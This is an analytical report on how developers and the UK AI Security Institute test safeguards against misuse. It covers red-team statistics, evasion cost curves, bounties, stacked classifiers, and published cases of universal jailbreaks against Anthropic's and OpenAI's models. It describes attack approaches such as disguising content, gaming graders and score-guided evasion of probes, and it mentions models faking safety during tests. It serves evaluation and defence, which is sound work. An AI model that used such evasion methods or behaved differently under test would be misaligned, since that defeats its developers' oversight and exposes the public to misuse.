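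The results also depend on how much detail an answer needs to pass. In the test of the prototype, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions when the researchers required half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered more than five when they required full detail. Neither threshold is obviously correct, so a developer should report the grades themselves, or at least the results at more than one threshold.

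Red teamers can also manipulate automated graders. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, not the classifiers. Some obtained very long answers that collected points because of their length. Others changed the questions until they were nearly harmless, but the answers still matched parts of the rubric. The researchers believed many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

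A later check showed how far the participants had strayed from the original questions. The researchers ran a random sample of the red team's prompts on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% succeeded. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded. This is a large reduction, but someone who saw only the second figure might assume that the classifiers had stopped 99.5% of dangerous requests. Every red-team test should include this control, which takes little extra work once the attempts exist. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a statistical framework that the institute developed for assessing the reliability of automated graders.

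### Wrong answers and retries

A novice who acts on a wrong answer may lose weeks. A tester who can submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and try again loses minutes. The developer therefore has to decide how much feedback testers get, and the example safety case has three options:

| Rule | What the tester knows | What happens after a wrong submission | How cautious it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised guesses | The question only | A heavy penalty, to represent the attacker's lost time | Least cautious, most realistic |
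| Free retries | The question only | No penalty, but a limit of one submission every five minutes | More cautious |
| Known answers | The question and the correct answer | No penalty, as with free retries | Most cautious, least realistic |

The hypothetical developer lets red teamers retry freely. Sharma and colleagues were stricter for most of their programme, allowing participants to submit once, learn which answers had passed and then try one more time.

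Testers often know the answers already, which weakens the case for penalising guesses. Someone who has worked on the same requests for months will remember the answers, and those to milder substitute questions may be on the internet. The penalty then has little effect, and the test is less realistic than it appears. Giving every tester the answers removes this problem, since the developer no longer has to guess who knows what. But testers can then cheat by putting the answer in the prompt and having the assistant repeat it, so the developer has to detect and disallow this.

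### Evasion cost curves

For each tester, the developer draws a curve with hours spent evading safeguards on one axis and requests fulfilled on the other. Suppose two testers each have 20 requests and 40 hours. Tester A fulfils none for 30 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all 20 in the remaining 10 hours. Tester B has to find a separate weakness for each request, which takes five hours each time, and finishes with eight fulfilled.

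At hour 30, Tester B has completed six requests and Tester A has completed none. But Tester A has found the more serious problem, because each request now takes Tester A only half an hour. Averaging the two curves would hide this, so the hypothetical developer combines them into a distribution, which gives a range of times for any number of requests. The developer then extends the trend beyond the hours tested and can later convert the result into an estimate of risk.

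Extrapolating the curve is probably the least reliable part of this procedure. Tester A's curve stayed flat for 30 hours and then changed, so a trend fitted to those hours would have been badly wrong. The example safety case recommends continuous testing partly for this reason, and it recommends more cautious extrapolation for developers that test only occasionally.

The hours are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues divided their usage logs into fixed-length periods and counted those in which each participant was active. They calibrated the totals against surveys, paying $50 for each reply regardless of the hours reported. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies on self-reports. An overestimate would make the safeguards look harder to evade than they are.

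### Adding the effect of bans and patches

The hypothetical developer does not ban accounts during the main test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more volatile. Instead, the system notifies a tester when it would have banned the account, and the developer adds a fixed number of hours to that tester's recorded time. The extra hours lower the tester's score, so testers still have a reason to avoid bans.

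To find out how many hours to add, a separate red team tries to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so specialists have to estimate how much time those would save. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks.

If the second red team finds that a replacement account takes 12 hours to get, the results for the two testers might look like this:

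| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the main test | 40 | 40 |
| Requests fulfilled | 20 | 8 |
| Bans the system would have imposed | 2 | 4 |
| Hours added for bans | 24 | 48 |
| Total evasion cost | 64 hours | 88 hours |

Each ban moves the rest of the tester's curve 12 hours to the right. If both of Tester A's bans come during the search, the first success moves from hour 30 to hour 54. According to GovAI, current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not fully address access controls or monitoring after release. Readers should therefore check whether an evasion time in a developer's report allows for bans.

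Patching causes a different problem, because in a test, Tester A could use up all 20 requests before the first of the hypothetical developer's daily updates. The developer assumes that a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, because the rest of the day goes on other work. The novice would therefore have used only a few requests by the time the patch arrived. To make the test match, the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Tester A would then get three answers before having to check whether the jailbreak still worked.

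The example safety case treats this change as conservative, which seems too generous. An attacker who expects a patch could ask all 20 questions on the first day and save the answers. This would work less well if the later questions depended on how the earlier steps went, but the specialists would need to show this dependence. If they can't, patching after three requests makes the safeguards stronger in the test than they are in reality.

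When jailbreaks are rare, the developer has few chances to see how patching performs in the main test. The developer can then evaluate patching separately by making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers. Each version serves as a "what if" scenario, so a single jailbreak provides several measurements of whether the patch works.

### When every attempt fails

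If a developer runs 60 sessions and none of them gets past the safeguards, the result is some evidence that the safeguards work, but does not prove it.

If each session succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)^60. This equals 0.05 when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. That is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, because at any higher rate, 60 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. A common shortcut approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of sessions, which gives 5%.

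So the result is compatible with about 50 successes among 1,000 comparable attackers. It is also compatible with none. Sixty sessions are too few to tell the difference, and the number needed for a tighter bound grows quickly:

| Sessions, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on success per session | Successes this allows among 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | about 390 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 50 |
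| 299 | 1% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The sessions are independent, so that the failure of one has no bearing on the next.
- The testers resemble the attackers in skill, resources and time, and each attacker makes one attempt of the same length as a session.
- The grading catches every success.
- The safeguards are the ones the attackers will face.
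- The developer chose the number of sessions in advance and reports all of them.

Independence is the assumption developers are most likely to break. If six people did ten sessions each, and success depends mostly on who is trying, the developer has tested closer to six attackers than 60. The upper bound could then be as high as 39%. Statistical methods exist for results grouped in this way, and UK AISI has published one called HiBayES.

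Attackers may also try more than once. At a success rate of 4.9% per session, someone who makes five independent attempts has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. And if one attacker posts a universal jailbreak online, the other 999 can use it instead of finding their own. The calculation doesn't account for this reuse, because it only puts an upper bound on how often people discover a way through.

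Skilled testers shift the result in the other direction. If they are better than the attackers, the attackers' true rate is probably lower than the testers' rate, and the bound is too pessimistic. This is one reason to hire experts even when the requirement concerns novices.

The same arithmetic applies to the test of Anthropic's prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively took part, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. They spent an average of about 26 hours each. Counting each person as one attempt gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.6%, or 16 successes among 1,000 similar people making a similar effort. This is considerably weaker evidence than thousands of hours of red teaming might suggest, but still much stronger than 60 short sessions would provide.

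Results based on very few successes need similar care. The exchange classifier's measured rate of serious vulnerabilities was about half that of the older pair of classifiers, but it is based on two discoveries in 226,000 queries. The 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.028 per thousand queries, which is above the older pair's measured rate. Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence of an improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in roughly a million queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. Even the pooled comparison wrongly treats every query as an independent attempt.

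### How a test goes wrong

A faulty test tends to produce the same result as a good safeguard, which is a low success rate. The developer and any reviewer therefore have to look for other signs:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Weak testers | They also fail against a version with a known weakness, or outsiders soon find what they missed. |
| Bored testers | Activity in the logs falls away, and people repeat old methods instead of trying new ones. |
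| Unrepresentative requests | A stage of the route to harm has no requests, or testers score well with answers that experts consider useless. |
| Safeguards unlike those deployed | The tested version and the released one refuse different shares of ordinary traffic, or have different thresholds. |
| Too little time | The curves are still rising at the end, or most of the successes come in the last few days. |

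A developer can easily check whether its red team is skilled enough if it already has versions of the model with different levels of protection. If the team can't defeat a lightly protected version, its failure against the fully protected one is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Skill made a difference with one of Anthropic's later designs, where outside experts found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants had missed.

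A developer that reports only how many people it invited to a red team can overstate how many took an active part. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype, and fewer than half were active, even though counting as active only required sending 15 queries and running into the classifiers three times.

The time needed can also differ greatly between systems. Testers found four jailbreaks that got past the older pair of classifiers and produced answers to all eight test questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. They reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found only one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. With a limit of 20 hours each, they might have found nothing in either system and rated the two as equally strong. Anthropic came to a similar view from its work with the two governments, where longer collaboration let testers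 learn the system and find more complex weaknesses.

Differences between the tested system and the released one can be hard to see. One report in the prototype test at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable for a study of classifiers. A developer testing a safeguard requirement should count it if the released product has the same error, because an attacker would get the same text whichever component was at fault.

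When a model has several sets of safeguards, GovAI recommends judging each major configuration separately, and a red-team result for one shouldn't be treated as a result for the others.

Finally, the model may behave differently in a test than in deployment. The hypothetical developer dismisses the possibility that its assistant is only pretending to be safe, partly because models in 2025 did not appear able to do this reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer with a more capable model than those would need new evidence for this claim.

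## Adding evidence from test sets, automated attacks, bounties and live use

Red teaming takes skilled people and a lot of time, so a developer can't repeat it after every small change to its safeguards. For step 3, UK AISI also accepts static evaluations, which run an existing set of requests through the safeguards, and automated robustness tests, which use AI to look for ways past them. It mentions bug bounty platforms as one way for third parties to gather evidence. The list of evidence types is open-ended, so a developer whose model is already in use can add monitoring data.

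### Fixed sets of harmful requests

A fixed set of test prompts takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test. For example, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) has 1,010 adversarial prompts, written by experts, about threats to national security and public safety, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Only 500 of the prompts are public, so a developer can't easily train on the rest. GovAI recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, so that readers can compare companies.

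Fixed test sets are most useful for detecting when a safeguard has become weaker. If a developer retrains a classifier and its block rate on the same requests falls from 95% to 80%, the retraining probably made it weaker.

A high block rate is much weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts. It is an average over attacks that somebody has already written, whereas an attacker needs only one that works and can keep trying. Anthropic tested its improved classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, which Sharma and colleagues built by combining known techniques, such as ciphers and translation, with ten questions on chemical weapons. They discarded prompts that failed even on an unguarded model, so the results don't count those failures as successful blocks. Anthropic puts the success rate against the guarded system at 4.4%, which would be about 250 attempts. An attacker who knew which attempts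 had worked could reuse them.

The researchers also found that no single technique got answers to all ten questions. This is better evidence about universal jailbreaks than the block rate, though it covers only the techniques in the set.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives a more extreme example. One safeguard in the study was a linear probe on the activations of Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The probe had a 93% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran an automated attack that could check the probe's score as it searched for prompts. The probe blocked none of the resulting prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the range the probe gave to harmless ones.

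Anthropic is more favourable towards probes and argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. This view and the experiment's result could both be right, since an outsider attacking Claude can't see the probe's score, and Anthropic's probe is part of a larger system that people have spent many hours attacking. But a developer couldn't have predicted from the 93% figure that the probe in the experiment would fail completely.

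### Fixed sets of harmless requests

The developer has to measure false refusals at the same threshold as the block rate. Otherwise it may report strong results from a strict setting and then loosen the setting after users complain, and the results would then no longer apply to the product.

The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, and found that the same settings blocked different shares of other harmless collections. When choosing their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues accepted false refusals on up to 5% of single questions from WildChat, but allowed a far lower rate on its multi-turn conversations.

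False refusals are likely to be most common near the boundary of what the safeguards cover. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a test set for biology safeguards, notes that methods for making vaccines can also help someone engineer a virus. A sample of ordinary traffic contains few questions about such methods, so a developer could report a false refusal rate of 0.1% on it and still have made the model nearly useless to virologists. Developers should use at least two sets of harmless requests, one drawn from everyday use and one of legitimate professional questions close to the forbidden subject.

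### Automated attacks as evidence

An automated attack can adapt to the safeguards, unlike a fixed test set, and a developer can rerun it after each update. It tests whether one search method, with a given budget and knowledge of the safeguards, can get past them. A successful attack reveals a weakness to repair, but a failed one may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the attack was poor.

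Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, a separate classifier, against two automated attacks. The first attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests without safeguards and 3% with the guard model. The second succeeded on 19% with the guard model, using one-thirtieth of the search budget. A developer that had run only the first attack would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about six.

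Results also vary between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, the correlation between the two sets of successes was only 0.62. Developers should therefore repeat each attack and report the method, the budget and what the attacker could see. They should also check that the attack doesn't share its techniques with the program that generated the classifier's training data. Otherwise, the test will mostly measure how well the classifier handles techniques it was trained on.

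Wang and colleagues point to two ways automated tests can be unrealistic. Much of the research involves searching for a single message that gets a forbidden answer, but models trained to resist such messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation, so the tests can understate the danger. They can also overstate it if they send unlimited queries without trying to hide their purpose, because a real service could ban the account or patch the weakness before an attack succeeded.

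### Bounty programmes

A bounty programme brings in more people and methods than a developer could get by hiring. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said such programmes could help against safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Anthropic chose the participants in its programme for the prototype classifiers from 800 applications. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the participant got answered, and paid a total of $95,000. The participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. Attackers can combine jailbreaks, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each person's reports. The most successful participant's pooled reports answered six of the ten questions in full detail.

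In February 2025, Anthropic held a public, eight-level jailbreak challenge on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new classifiers. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's later statement that its bounty turned up one universal jailbreak presumably refers to this challenge.

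The first programme's result was therefore accurate for the prototype but a poor predictor of what a different group of attackers would do to a related system. The last two teams also show that an attacker can get everything without a universal jailbreak, so a programme that counts only universal jailbreaks will miss some serious failures.

OpenAI's narrower *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) accepted applications from 23 April to 22 June. Participants had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive $25,000, though OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. The programme covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so its results provide little evidence about products with different safeguards.

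In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. The announcement did not include the number of participants, their hours or any successes. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether the higher reward means that the safeguards held or that too few people tried to break them.

The novice in the example safety case has less than $30,000, so someone who finds a jailbreak and could sell it to either OpenAI or the novice should prefer OpenAI's $50,000 reward. If nobody claims the reward over a long period, this is some evidence that no suitable jailbreak is for sale at a price a novice could pay. The inference fails if the people who find jailbreaks never apply, or if the bounty's rules exclude their jailbreaks.

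Some capable people may not apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks impose non-disclosure agreements with no time limit. The companies also grade submissions themselves, using criteria that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks to developers and are pressing for changes, so they are not neutral. Still, a developer that decides what counts as a universal jailbreak has an obvious interest in deciding that a submission isn't one. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open and has no such non-disclosure agreement, but it doesn't pay.

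Bounties are also fairly expensive. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, earlier estimated that trying out a new programme would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of full-time work.

### Monitoring data from live use

Live traffic is the best source for estimating the false refusal rate because it contains the requests people really make. A developer can estimate the rate before releasing a new safeguard by testing it on past traffic, as Sharma and colleagues did with conversations from Claude.ai. The version of their improved classifiers that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while a version that covered all four kinds of weapon wrongly flagged about 1.74% of live traffic.

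The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers track how well detection performs after release, how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed. These figures necessarily omit attacks the developer doesn't detect.

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which ten are serious attempts at misuse. Its classifier catches nine of these and also flags 0.05% of the harmless conversations, or about 500. Only nine of the 509 flagged conversations are real attempts, so staff can infer almost nothing about the number of attempts from the number of flags. The tenth attempt is among the remaining 999,491 conversations. If staff read 10,000 of those at random, they have about a 1% chance of finding it.

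A fall in detected attacks is also ambiguous, because the attackers may have given up or may have found a method that the classifier doesn't detect. Keeping logs helps, because when the developer learns of a new jailbreak, it can search them again to see who used it earlier. The Forum recommends doing this to find attacks that a classifier misses, but acknowledges that keeping so many conversations raises privacy concerns.

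### Combining tests of the parts with tests of the whole

Developers often test safeguards one at a time, which the Forum notes finds problems earlier and shows which component caused them. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of the whole system can miss a useless safeguard when a strong one makes up for it. In Anthropic's tests on a sample of its red team's prompts, 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers, which is the only figure that a single test of the finished system would have produced.

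The trouble starts when a developer tests each part separately and multiplies the results. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that both will miss only 1%. This is correct only if their failures are independent. For two safeguards that see the same input, and either of which can block it, the probability that both miss is

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

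where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges screening agents' actions each missed 10.5% of the harmful ones and jointly missed 5.2%, when independence would have given 1.1%. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The second judge still helped, but far less than multiplication would suggest.

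Failures can be correlated even when the safeguards have nothing in common. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy to disguise, and each of two safeguards misses 20% of those and none of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. If they fail independently on the easily disguised requests, both miss 4% of them. That is 2% of all harmful requests, twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a strong effect of this kind in a system with seven safeguards. Differences in how easy it was to get each answer from the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the correlation among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model.

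They also attacked the assembled system and compared the results with estimates from the separate tests. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to be useful, the estimates were too low for how often attacks succeeded. They were also too low for false refusals, at 60% when the measured rate was 83%. These rates come from a demanding experiment on old, small models, and no company would release a product that performed this way. But the estimates were off because safeguards run in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt or adds to it changes the input to the next. The same may well happen in other systems.

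In some designs, miss rates don't multiply even in theory. In Anthropic's newer system, the second stage examines only what the probe flags as suspicious, so an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the second stage. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 2% + (98% × 5%), or 6.9%. The first stage's average accuracy can also be misleading. *RADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems with several components, gives the example of a router that is accurate on average but misroutes high-severity cases to the path that uses less compute.

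In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, bans and patches depend partly on what the classifiers flag, so they can fail when the classifiers do. An attack that the classifiers miss won't lead to a ban, and the developer may not learn that a patch is needed. A developer that added an average ban delay to every attack, instead of counting only the bans the system would have imposed, would include delays from bans that never happen.

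A reasonable way to combine the evidence would be this:

1. Run the same attacks through every classifier with blocking turned off, and record each verdict. This measures how often they fail together, so nobody has to assume it.
2. Turn blocking on and attack the assembled system, using people, automated tools or both. Treat this as the main result.
3. Test separately only what would disrupt the main test, such as bans, and write down which other safeguards it depends on.
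4. Where the parts predict a better result than the whole system achieves, use the result for the whole system and look for the cause.

The table compares the kinds of evidence. The bounty cost is Rethink Priorities' estimate, and the other costs are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful set | Do the safeguards stop known attacks, and did an update break anything? | The attacks don't adapt. | Low to run, moderate to write |
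| Fixed harmless set | How many legitimate requests do the safeguards refuse? | The rate depends heavily on which requests are in the set. | Low, but specialist questions need experts |
| Automated attack | Can this search method get through with this budget? | A failure may only mean that the attack was weak. | Moderate, mostly computing |
| Bounty programme | Can a varied group of outsiders get through for this reward? | Capable people may stay away, and the developer often does the grading. | $50,000 to $500,000, plus one to six months of work |
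| Live monitoring | What do real users experience, and which attacks does the system detect? | Undetected attacks don't appear in the data. | Continuing staff time, and some loss of user privacy |
| Tests of single safeguards | Which part is weak? | Failures may be correlated. | Low to moderate |

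## What the institute's red teams found

By December 2025, the institute's red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's first public analysis of two years of testing, gives this result. The jailbreaks reliably got answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute doesn't say how many systems that was. It had studied more than 30 by then, but that count includes systems studied for their capabilities or for other reasons, so it may have tested the safeguards of far fewer.

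In 2024, relatively basic attacks defeated the models tested. By 2025, some systems took an expert most of a working day to defeat.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The main evidence for this improvement is a comparison of two leading systems, which the institute doesn't name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert red teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system, and it worked on 98% of requests. On the newer system, finding one took more than seven hours, and it worked on 89%. The institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

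The ratio partly reflects the difference between reusing a jailbreak and developing one. On the older system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the newer system, the expert had to develop a new attack.

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. This is a plausible judgement, but it hasn't been measured. A novice may also be able to get help. The novice in the example safety case has up to $30,000, enough to pay an expert for much more than seven hours of work. Whether the newer system would withstand an attack by such a person depends largely on how hard it is to find an expert willing to help.

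Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and the institute presents them as an example of what certain developers have achieved. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, refers to "huge strides" in safeguards. The report is more cautious and says that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured.

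### Differences between developers and kinds of misuse

Three other comparisons in the report show how large these differences are. Each figure is the expert time needed to develop a strong universal jailbreak.

| What differs | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (two recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| Kind of request (same model) | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
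| Access to the weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

The AI Security Institute attributes the gap between developers mainly to how much each company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its models get the strongest ones. The gap between kinds of misuse exists because some monitoring models cover only one category of harm, and because categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block.

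*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, describes how a model can look very robust in its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, yet people post harmful answers from it soon after its release. Both the card and the posts can be accurate, because the posts may concern subjects that the strongest safeguards don't cover. A result on biological misuse is therefore evidence about biological misuse only. Even that may overstate what the result shows, since the institute found that coverage varied within categories and that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

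The institute examined whether more capable models have stronger safeguards, using attacks from a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on the GPQA science questions with how often the attacks succeeded against it. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The comparison didn't include how much each company spent on defence, so the institute's claim that spending is what matters rests on its experience with the developers. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the next model will be harder to break just because it is better at science.

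### Anthropic's classifiers

The Trends Report doesn't name the systems in its safeguard comparisons. For named systems, much of the public record comes from the developers.

In September 2025, Anthropic said that the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had tested several versions of the company's classifier safeguards, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and had found weaknesses before and after release. The teams also had versions of the model without safeguards, which let them judge precisely how harmful an answer was. At critical times they were in daily contact with the company.

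The teams found more than one universal jailbreak. Most of the weaknesses Anthropic lists involved disguising harmful content so the classifiers did not recognise it.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its classifiers' ability to detect disguised content. For one universal jailbreak, the company concluded that patching the single attack would not solve the underlying problem, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. It did not describe the new structure. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues presented in 2026 fixes a weakness of this general kind and may be part of that structure, though Anthropic has not confirmed this in its account.

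The teams also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it should monitor its models after release and how quickly it could respond to an attack. This help may have been as useful as the jailbreaks, even though it doesn't produce a number.

Anthropic reports the two governments' findings together, so outsiders can't tell which came from the British team. It doesn't report how many hours the testing took or how many universal jailbreaks the testers found. Anthropic said it was using a recent jailbreak, which the testers had developed with an automated system, to strengthen its safeguards, so at least one weakness was still being addressed when it published. The account is good evidence that expert teams could break these classifiers and that Anthropic acted on the findings, but very weak evidence about how long the repaired version would withstand attack.

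### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), on the same day. It covers the institute's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute began these tests in May 2025 and continued them through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user.

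OpenAI's safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out anything related to biology, and a second model, which reasons before it answers, decided whether the user could see the reply. OpenAI also scanned conversations to find users who should be banned.

The institute's testers had access to much of this system. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning, from which an attacker can learn a great deal about why an attempt failed. OpenAI could switch off individual safeguards so that the testers could study the others, and it disabled account bans. The two sides met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

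OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, but OpenAI later reproduced all seven attacks in early versions of ChatGPT agent. It patched all of them and planned to give the institute the updated system for more tests. Over the whole collaboration, which also included GPT-5, the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

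In response, OpenAI retrained classifiers, corrected how its systems enforced its policies, and changed parts of the product where harmful material could bypass the moderation system. The last of these changes is a good argument for testing the finished product, because a team that tested only the classifiers could not have found a route around them. OpenAI also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks and measured its monitoring against them, which is a sensible way to check that an old weakness has not returned.

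The other testers of ChatGPT agent had less success. OpenAI engaged 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all of the defences. Someone who saw only FAR.AI's result could reasonably have thought the full system was secure. The institute had more time and much better access, and the teams may also have tested different versions.

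OpenAI reports that by the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal attacks on the full system were still possible, but finding them took sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker who tried this, and that the attacker would eventually be banned.

The inference is reasonable, but bans were turned off during the institute's tests, so these tests could not confirm it. In a separate check, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts of every red teamer who had been active. This result would be more encouraging if the testers had been trying to avoid a ban, as a real attacker would. The flags also came from developing the attacks, so someone who buys or copies a finished jailbreak, and skips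 most of that stage, may set off far fewer.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another difficulty. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that red teamers found, so it is unclear how hard the remaining ones are to find. The institute later said that attacks had become harder to develop, which partly answers this. But it didn't say how many hours they took, and "sophisticated" could describe a day's work or a month's.

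(OpenAI's account also describes two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. CAISI found those. They concern attacks on a user and not misuse by one, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day.)

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, the published tests turned to hacking. The institute evaluated GPT-5.5 that spring, and its red team developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. A New York Times article that appeared in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also puts the time taken to break OpenAI's newest chatbot at about six hours, presumably in the same test.

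OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes to a configuration issue. The six hours therefore apply to a version that OpenAI later changed. The published result doesn't show whether the final safeguards were much stronger or stopped only the attack the institute had reported.

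Six hours is still much longer than the 10 minutes the Trends Report gives for a non-biological request. This may mean developers had begun to defend against hacking almost as seriously as against biological misuse. But the two figures come from different models, and the institute doesn't say what the earlier request was about.

OpenAI supplied the requests in this test and in the earlier biological ones, although the example safety case recommends keeping such requests from the people who build the safeguards. The institute's success doesn't depend on who supplied the requests, because the jailbreak worked on all of them. But a developer that checks a patch only against its own list of requests may not notice that the same jailbreak still works on others.

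The next model, GPT-5.6, was no more resistant to the institute's attacks. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of the system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced the institute's reported attacks and took measures against them.

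In its *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI defends its safeguards by arguing that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take far more effort and the model's work would get worse. This is a fair argument about jailbreaks that work only once, but it doesn't apply to one that keeps working throughout a long task, which is what the institute found. OpenAI recognises the difference and says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It expects some to exist for any model and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

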